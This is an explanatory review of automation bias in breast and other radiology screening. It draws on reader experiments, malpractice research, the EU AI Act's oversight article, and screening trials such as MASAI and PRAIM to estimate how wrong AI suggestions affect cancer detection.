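One group of radiologists saw only the suggestions. Another could also open a heatmap hand-drawn by a senior radiologist. A third could open the heatmap and a bar chart of how much features such as the shape of a mass had supposedly influenced the AI. The other four groups had both explanations but differed in what they watched beforehand: a video about the promise of medical AI, one about its pitfalls, one about both, or nothing.

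The radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases that had one, but they looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had given two reasons why explanations might fail. Busy readers may use explanations selectively to justify a decision they already favour, and a sophisticated-looking explanation may make the AI seem sound whether or not they examine it.

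The experiment was too small to exclude a modest benefit. If the seven groups were about equal in size, each had about 13 radiologists, who together saw about 105 wrong suggestions, so two groups could differ by about 12 percentage points by chance. The experiment also had no unaided baseline. Radiologists who did not open the suggestion were right 61% of the time, but they chose when to skip it, and they mostly did well without it on clearly normal or clearly abnormal breasts.

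The results show why general scepticism is a poor remedy. When the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. They scored 64% overall, but would have scored 73% by copying every suggestion. In about a quarter of the cases where they chose too low a category, the AI had shown them the right one. Nearly all of these decisions came from radiologists who read at least five mammograms a week.

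Other experiments found that explanations helped. The clearest example is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest radiographs with an AI that either explained its output or did not. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without them (95% interval for the difference 1.1 to 8.3 points). Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the whole gain came from specificity, which must have been about 77% with explanations and 68% without. This makes sense if readers use explanations to check suspicious spots, because a heatmap can't show them a lesion that the AI missed.

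*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* also reports a benefit, in four radiologists at one institute. They sorted 200 lesions, all previously rated category 4, into benign and malignant, then sorted them again six weeks later. This let the researchers measure how often the radiologists changed their answers regardless of the AI, which few of these experiments do. In Milan, heatmaps halved the rate at which radiologists followed the AI's shifted categories, though the session with heatmaps came last.

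The type of explanation may also matter. In the chest radiograph experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024), explanations that pointed to an area of the image helped doctors only when the AI's advice was right.

Explanations seem to be better at raising trust than at exposing errors. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* reviewed seven imaging studies. In four, explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten British nuclear medicine radiologists judged how far lung cancers had spread, with help from a simulated AI. All three kinds of explanation made them more willing to adopt the AI, and they thought the explanations were useful for confirming or challenging its answers. Pesapane proposes teaching residents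 that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Judging the image first

A radiologist who has seen the AI's answer may look for features that fit it. If she commits to her own reading first, she has to search the image on her own, and any later change is deliberate. Pesapane calls this order "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on the AI's answer.

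The CAD literature gives some support to having radiologists read images before they see prompts. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues point out that in the experiments by Zheng et al., the poor prompts that lowered radiologists' performance were available from the start. They also cite a 2007 study of lung nodule detection on CT that compared showing prompts from the start with showing them after an unaided reading. By their account, radiologists who had prompts from the start read faster than radiologists without CAD but had lower sensitivity.

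The Milan experiment came closest to testing, with a modern type of suggestion, whether it helps to have radiologists answer before seeing the suggestion. They went along with the shifted category only about two percentage points less often when they answered first. However, the two halves of the experiment used different mammograms, and six radiologists are too few to settle the question.

Having radiologists answer before they see the AI's output may reduce omission errors but do little against commission errors. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, radiologists assessed lung nodules on CT and then saw the AI's output. They changed which nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, and in 23 of those they added nodules. They raised the estimated chance of cancer in 24 of the 32 assessments where they changed it. They rarely withdrew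 a nodule on the grounds that the AI had not found it. The Swedish mammogram readers, by contrast, gave their two answers in separate sessions, and most of their changes were from positive to negative. A reader who has just reported something may be reluctant to take it back, but she can still add whatever the AI has falsely marked.

The Munich neuroradiologists saved 36 seconds per scan when the software's marks were already on the screen. Reading each scan before seeing the marks would lose that saving and add the time needed to check them afterwards. Even at ten seconds a case, this separate check would add almost 17 minutes to a session of 100 mammograms. A hospital that bought the software to shorten its waiting list has little reason to accept this, and a hurried reader may treat the first reading as a formality.

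Michael Bernstein, who led the 2023 chest radiograph experiment, told AJMC (2026) that the best way to compare workflows is to have radiologists interpret the same cases under each one. He added that such studies take a lot of time and resources.

### Showing when the AI is unsure

Agarwal's radiologists lost accuracy when the AI's own prediction was uncertain, so it might help to tell readers when to ignore it. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and her colleagues presented a system that does this at RSNA's 2026 annual conference. According to Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, the system puts each mammogram in one of three zones. The AI's positive results are reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and its negative results are reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, the radiologist should rely on her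 own assessment.

| | Sensitivity | Share of negative results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

Specificity and the area under the ROC curve did not differ significantly. (The summary at the top of Hall's article gives the last sensitivity as 93%.)

The comparison with unaided interpretation suggests that the team tested radiologists and not only the algorithm, and Bahl said that "larger reader studies are needed". But Hall doesn't give the number of readers or cases. He also doesn't say whether radiologists saw the zones while reading, or whether the team calculated afterwards what would have happened if radiologists had followed the zones. The study may have been very small, since the three sensitivities exactly match 37, 44 and 57 correct answers out of 60.

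The test set was clearly enriched with cancers, since a third of the mammograms that unaided readers called negative showed cancer. In ordinary screening, well over 99% of negative results are correct, even for a mediocre reader.

The zones should help most when the AI's prediction is uncertain. They may do harm when the AI confidently places a cancer in the rule-out zone, because the reader then sees a wrong result presented as reliable, which might make her less careful than an ordinary missing mark would. These cases matter most for automation bias, but the published averages don't show how often they occurred.

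### Teaching and feedback

Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after learning about the two kinds of error, but just as many omission errors. For radiology, Gaube and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a calibration phase in which doctors work through chosen cases that show an AI's strengths and weaknesses. The lung nodule experiment compared different tutorials for introducing radiologists to the software, and the type of tutorial had no significant effect on their assessments.

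Doctors might still learn from experience if they see what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians recruited online. The most common specialty was general medicine, and the task did not involve images.

The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them "highly sensitive" to a new drug and the other half "lowly sensitive", but recovery did not depend on the label. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. The correct rating was the difference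 between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 1, "lowly sensitive" | Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 2, "lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who received the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

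In the first experiment, following the label produced evidence that seemed to confirm it. With these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who counted recoveries without considering who had been treated would conclude that the AI was right.

That can't explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. The physicians could have discovered that the drug was useless by comparing treated and untreated patients, but they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Vinas and colleagues connect the result to earlier findings that people credit a treatment when they use it often and most patients get better anyway.

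In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this one was predicted how they treated patients.

The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the drug, so some deference was reasonable, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. A radiologist can check the AI's suggestion against the image, which she has years of training in reading. But she gets much worse feedback. The physicians learned the outcome of every decision within seconds, while a radiologist who accepts a wrong "normal" may not hear about the cancer for a year or two, if ever. When she recalls a woman, she can find out the result within weeks. She will therefore learn much more from experience about the AI's false alarms than about its misses.

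Pesapane suggests that radiologists write a line every time they overrule the AI or change their reading to match it. After a year, the record would show where the tool fails in their department. This seems sensible, but a radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion without first forming her own opinion has no disagreement to write down. The record would also omit cancers that both she and the AI missed, unless the department checked later diagnoses.

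### How malpractice law can reward agreement

A reader who correctly judges the AI to be wrong may still hesitate to overrule it. Bernstein's sham-AI experiment tested whether keeping the AI's result on file affects radiologists' decisions, but the results were inconclusive. His group has since studied how juries would treat the radiologist.

In a 2025 experiment, members of the public acting as jurors blamed radiologists more for missing an abnormality that an AI had found. According to Brown University, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case. One version left out AI, and the others varied whether the AI had detected the abnormality and whether the jurors learned its error rates.

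*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied how the radiologist worked with the AI. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a drug that dissolves blood clots and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that she had interpreted it twice, first without the AI and then with it.

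Among jurors who read about a single interpretation, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) among those who read about two (p = 0.0002). Penn State describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single interpretation, though these figures give 41%.

The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the jurors were judging her procedure. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process, while a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. But the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. Perhaps jurors thought she had more right to disagree with it after looking twice.

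Unlike people who read a short description, a jury hears expert witnesses and argues over a verdict. AJMC (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI itself misses the abnormality.

This kind of liability can change a decision, as an invented example shows. Suppose missing a disease is nine times as bad as ordering an unneeded scan. A radiologist who weighs only the patient's interests should order the scan when the chance of disease is above 10%, because among ten patients at that threshold, one missed disease (1 × 9) is as bad as nine unneeded scans (9 × 1). Now suppose the AI has flagged the image, and the legal risk of overruling it makes a miss feel 19 times as bad as an unneeded scan. Her threshold falls to 5%. Patients with a chance of disease between 5% and 10% now get a scan only because the AI flagged them, even if she has fully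 considered its opinion and still thinks they are probably healthy.

The radiologist in this example did not make a perceptual error, and neither training nor heatmaps would change her decision. Two of the Munich radiologists described much the same pressure.

Agreeing with an AI can also protect physicians from blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient then came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants blamed physicians who accepted the advice less than those who rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual treatment did not reduce blame in the same way.

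In November 2026, Bettelheim and Owens reported in *Docs' AI risk*, an Axios newsletter, that researchers had tested legal scenarios on mock juries and found that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Bettelheim and Owens attribute part of the problem to a public assumption that AI is never wrong. That assumption would explain why jurors in Bernstein's research were more lenient once they knew the AI's error rates.

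The American Medical Association called in 2026 for federal and state legislation to protect physicians when AI products used as intended injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, *Docs' AI angst*, 2026). It also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data, and hospitals that require the use of a particular product to be responsible for the harm it causes.

Disclosure could help a radiologist defend disagreeing with the AI, because she could show a jury how often the product raises false alarms. The liability shield will make agreement even safer for doctors if it covers those who follow wrong advice but not those who reject right advice.

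### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

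Software that helps diagnose disease generally counts as high-risk in the EU when it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postpones the duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 and August 2027 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, which should include most radiology software.

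Making readers aware of automation bias was among the less effective remedies in the experiments, and the right to override the AI does not help a reader who has not noticed that it is wrong. Article 14 requires more than awareness, and a manufacturer could partly meet it by showing the AI's uncertainty or by hiding its output until the reader has answered. But the article does not require either design or specify how many of the AI's errors a reader should catch.

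## 2023 to 2026: wrong suggestions in working screening programmes

Screening programmes in Sweden and Germany began using AI to screen large numbers of women in 2021, and the published results now cover more than 600,000 examinations. These results can be used to check the reader experiments, because the patients were real and none of the AI's errors were planted.

### Why laboratory figures may not carry over

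In the Nottingham experiment, the software had missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases. If a screening AI misses six cancers among 10,000 women, a reader sees such a case about once every 1,700 examinations, nearly 400 times less often than the Nottingham readers did. At that rate, the total harm from deference should be much smaller, even if readers defer just as much each time.

Enriched test sets also change how readers behave without AI. Swedish radiologists found many more cancers in such a set than the original screeners had found among the same women, so readers in a laboratory start with more correct answers that a wrong AI suggestion could change.

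Radiologists in experiments also know that no patient depends on them, which may make them check the AI less carefully than they would at work. Because few radiologists take part, a couple of unusual readers can change the average a lot. Routine use of CAD in the United States brought no established benefit, which is another reason to look at results from practice.

### Readers miss more cancers when cancer is rare

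The rarity of AI errors could also make each one more dangerous, because people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this effect on breast radiologists at a large American hospital.

Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, under fictitious names. This raised the share of examinations with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the extra cases. One radiologist read each case, and together they missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Nine months after the last reading, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours. Half of these cases had cancer, and the radiologists missed 12% of the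 cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

False alarms instead fell from 27% in the session to 20% in the clinic, though the difference could be due to chance. Both changes fit a shift in the readers' threshold. When cancer is rare, readers need stronger evidence before they call something suspicious, and they may also stop searching sooner.

One condition was a clinic and the other a test, so they differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. But a clinic also has interruptions and deadlines, which could have increased misses. The radiologists missed these cancers even with marks from the older CAD software on the images.

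AI can make cancer even rarer on part of a reader's list. In the German programme, radiologists using AI found one cancer in about 7,700 examinations that the AI considered normal, compared with one in 64 of the others. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists who read a low-risk list to become less sensitive and more specific. Prevalence changes much less on the remaining list. Wolfe, whose editorial Hall quotes, calculated that removing half of the examinations from a list with 0.4% prevalence would raise prevalence among the rest only to 0.8%.

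Having readers search an image before they see the computer's prompts may help. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared prompts that appeared with the image and prompts that appeared after participants had searched it. Participants who searched first missed fewer rare cancers without raising more false alarms.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is the strongest test of AI in screening because it was randomised. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women in southwest Sweden had either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

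In an interim analysis, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported 244 cancers found with AI and 203 without it. The recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, but 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025) extended the analysis to all the women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

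*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which concern cancers found between screening rounds. These interval cancers include some that a reader missed, so harm from deference to the AI should appear among them.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
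|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

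The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Judging by the rates, radiologists using AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but the women they screened had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening round, or never. Finding such cancers raises sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers. If the radiologists without AI had found 76 more of them, their sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to about 78%.

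Any harm from radiologists deferring to the AI in MASAI did not outweigh the AI's benefits, but the trial can't measure how much they deferred. Radiologists may have dismissed some of the interval cancers in the AI group because of a low score, and the AI's marks may have kept others from being missed. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnie that her team is still studying how the AI influences readers and which interval cancers the readers missed.

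### PRAIM and the "normal" tag

The German PRAIM study gives a closer view of how radiologists respond to reassurance from AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

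Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use Vara's viewer. The researchers counted an examination in the AI group if at least one radiologist used it. After adjusting for who read the images and what the AI had predicted, they estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

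The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as "normal". Radiologists could see this tag in their list before opening the images, and could read all the tagged examinations one after another. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software displayed an alert, called the safety net, and marked the suspicious area, but only after the radiologist had judged the examination normal.

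Eisemann and colleagues write that this approach limits automation bias. That is plausible for false marks, because the radiologist gives her own answer before seeing them. But she sees the reassuring tag before she looks at the images, as in an AI-first workflow. Eisemann and colleagues also suggest that the tags may exploit automation bias by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women.

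The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with no AI prediction and 99 seconds for those that triggered the safety net. The team could not measure reading times without the AI. Examinations with nothing suspicious are probably quicker to read anyway, so the 16 seconds alone doesn't show that the tag made radiologists less careful.

The cancers that radiologists found despite a "normal" tag are more informative. The table compares how radiologists handled tagged examinations in the two groups.

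| Examinations the AI tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers, little more than half of the roughly 36 they would have found at the control group's rate. This is what one would expect if the tag led them to miss cancers.

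However, the counts are small, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. The women also weren't randomly assigned. Some radiologists read tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, which had better tools for suspicious images. If a radiologist switched when she noticed something on a tagged examination, any cancer in it would count in the control group. Some control readings also came from radiologists who had already seen the tag.

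Radiologists using the AI sent tagged examinations to the consensus conference as often as the control group did and recalled slightly more of the women, which is evidence against simple deference. If the tag had made them dismiss borderline features, both rates should have fallen. The tag may have affected which women they recalled, or it may have had no effect.

Radiologists saw the safety net's alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be too strong, because in 59% of the AI group, one of the two radiologists read without AI and might have flagged some of them. Even so, 204 is many times the 16 or so cancers that radiologists may have missed because of the tag.

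Radiologists rejected a little over half of the alerts. Nobody yet knows how many women with rejected alerts had cancer, or how many cancers the AI tagged normal and both radiologists missed, because the researchers need two or three years of follow-up.

### What panels do when only the AI is suspicious

Deference can also occur after the first readings. In many European programmes, if any reader flags a mammogram, a panel of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and Lunit's software independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared the panel's decisions according to which readers had flagged the mammogram.

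| Who flagged the mammogram | Mammograms | Panel recalled | Of those recalled, had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI, although cancer was far more common among the recalled women whom only the AI had flagged. This looks like the opposite of automation bias. In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers suggest that programmes may recall too few of the women the AI flags, and so underestimate what AI can do.

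Another explanation they offer is that the AI may flag signs that radiologists find less obvious. By definition, two radiologists had already judged the AI-only mammograms normal, so it isn't surprising that a panel of their colleagues usually agreed.

Whether the panel should have recalled many more women depends on how many of the 1,800 it dismissed had cancer. If 1% did, the panel missed 18 cancers, almost as many as the 19 it found. The high share of cancers among the recalled women doesn't settle this, because if a panel recalls only the most convincing 5% of the AI's flags, cancer will be common among them even if it is very rare among the other 95%. The researchers planned to check how many of the dismissed women had cancer once enough time had passed for interval cancers to appear.

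*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a Hungarian programme that used AI as an additional reader after the usual two. The AI flagged 7% to 11% of examinations for further review. The reviewers recalled 70 more women, so they must have dismissed nearly all the flagged examinations. Of the additional recalls, 24 led to a cancer diagnosis.

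In both programmes, the radiologists reviewing the AI's flags knew that most were false. They could also look for the problem in a particular place. In the experiments, experienced mammogram readers resisted wrong suggestions best when they could do this.

### The balance among 10,000 women

None of these studies planted errors, because that would have put patients at risk. Most also don't report how readers who saw the AI's output handled the cancers the AI missed. A calculation can combine the experimental results with realistic numbers, but its result depends heavily on its assumptions.

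Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer. The AI flags 54 of the cancers and misses six. Suppose also that readers' sensitivity on the six missed cancers falls from 71% to 39%, as in Nottingham, and that the AI's marks raise it by 4 percentage points on the other 54.

- Cancers lost: 6 × (0.71 − 0.39) = 1.9
- Cancers gained: 54 × 0.04 = 2.2

The two almost cancel. More generally, if the AI misses *m* of the 60 cancers, readers lose *l* points on those and gain *g* points on the rest, the net change is:

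net change = (60 − m) × g − m × l

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The figures are rounded.

| Assumption | Lost | Gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.9 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| The AI misses 3 cancers | 1.0 | 2.3 | +1.3 |
| The AI misses 15 cancers | 4.8 | 1.8 | −3.0 |
| Readers lose 12 points on missed cancers | 0.7 | 2.2 | +1.4 |
| Readers gain 2 points on the others | 1.9 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
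| Readers gain 10 points on the others | 1.9 | 5.4 | +3.5 |

The number of cancers the AI misses depends on where the hospital sets the threshold. In the Los Angeles study, the AI missed the equivalent of roughly three cancers out of 60 at the lower threshold and 15 at the higher one. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation in which sorting examinations by AI score would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening, or between one and two out of 60. The number can also change when a product moves to a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that researchers had to recalibrate the threshold of Google's system when they ran it at 12 British sites.

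The 71% and 39% come from selected hard cases, and a starting sensitivity of 71% is probably too high for practice. In the British study, which followed women for 39 months, the first reader found only 43.7% of all cancers, including those the AI could detect. If readers working alone found half of the six cancers, and AI reduced this in the same proportion as in Nottingham, they would miss 1.4 more cancers with AI instead of 1.9 more.

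Wrong AI suggestions can only make readers miss cancers that they would otherwise have found, and data from the programmes suggest a limit on that number. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists reading independently of the AI found 18 cancers that it had not flagged, or 3.3 per 10,000 women. In PRAIM's control group, radiologists found about 1.2 cancers tagged normal per 10,000 women screened. If the tag caused the whole difference between the PRAIM groups, it made readers miss about 0.6 cancers per 10,000 women, a third of the loss in the first calculation.

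The net gains in practice were much larger than those in the table. Radiologists found 10 more cancers per 10,000 women in PRAIM and 14 more in MASAI. Either the AI raised their detection rate for the cancers it flagged by much more than 4 points, or many of the additional cancers are not among the 60 in the calculation because they would not have caused symptoms for years.

Detecting an extra cancer doesn't always make up for missing another. In PRAIM, about 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers detected per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, which may never become invasive. Nobody knows whether the cancers that readers miss because they trust the AI are similar.

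Among the 9,940 women without cancer, a one-percentage-point change in specificity adds or removes about 99 false alarms. Specificity did not change in MASAI.

A loss of two cancers per 10,000 women, as in the first calculation, could have gone unnoticed in MASAI. It would add about ten interval cancers to the AI group, and chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two groups by about 13.
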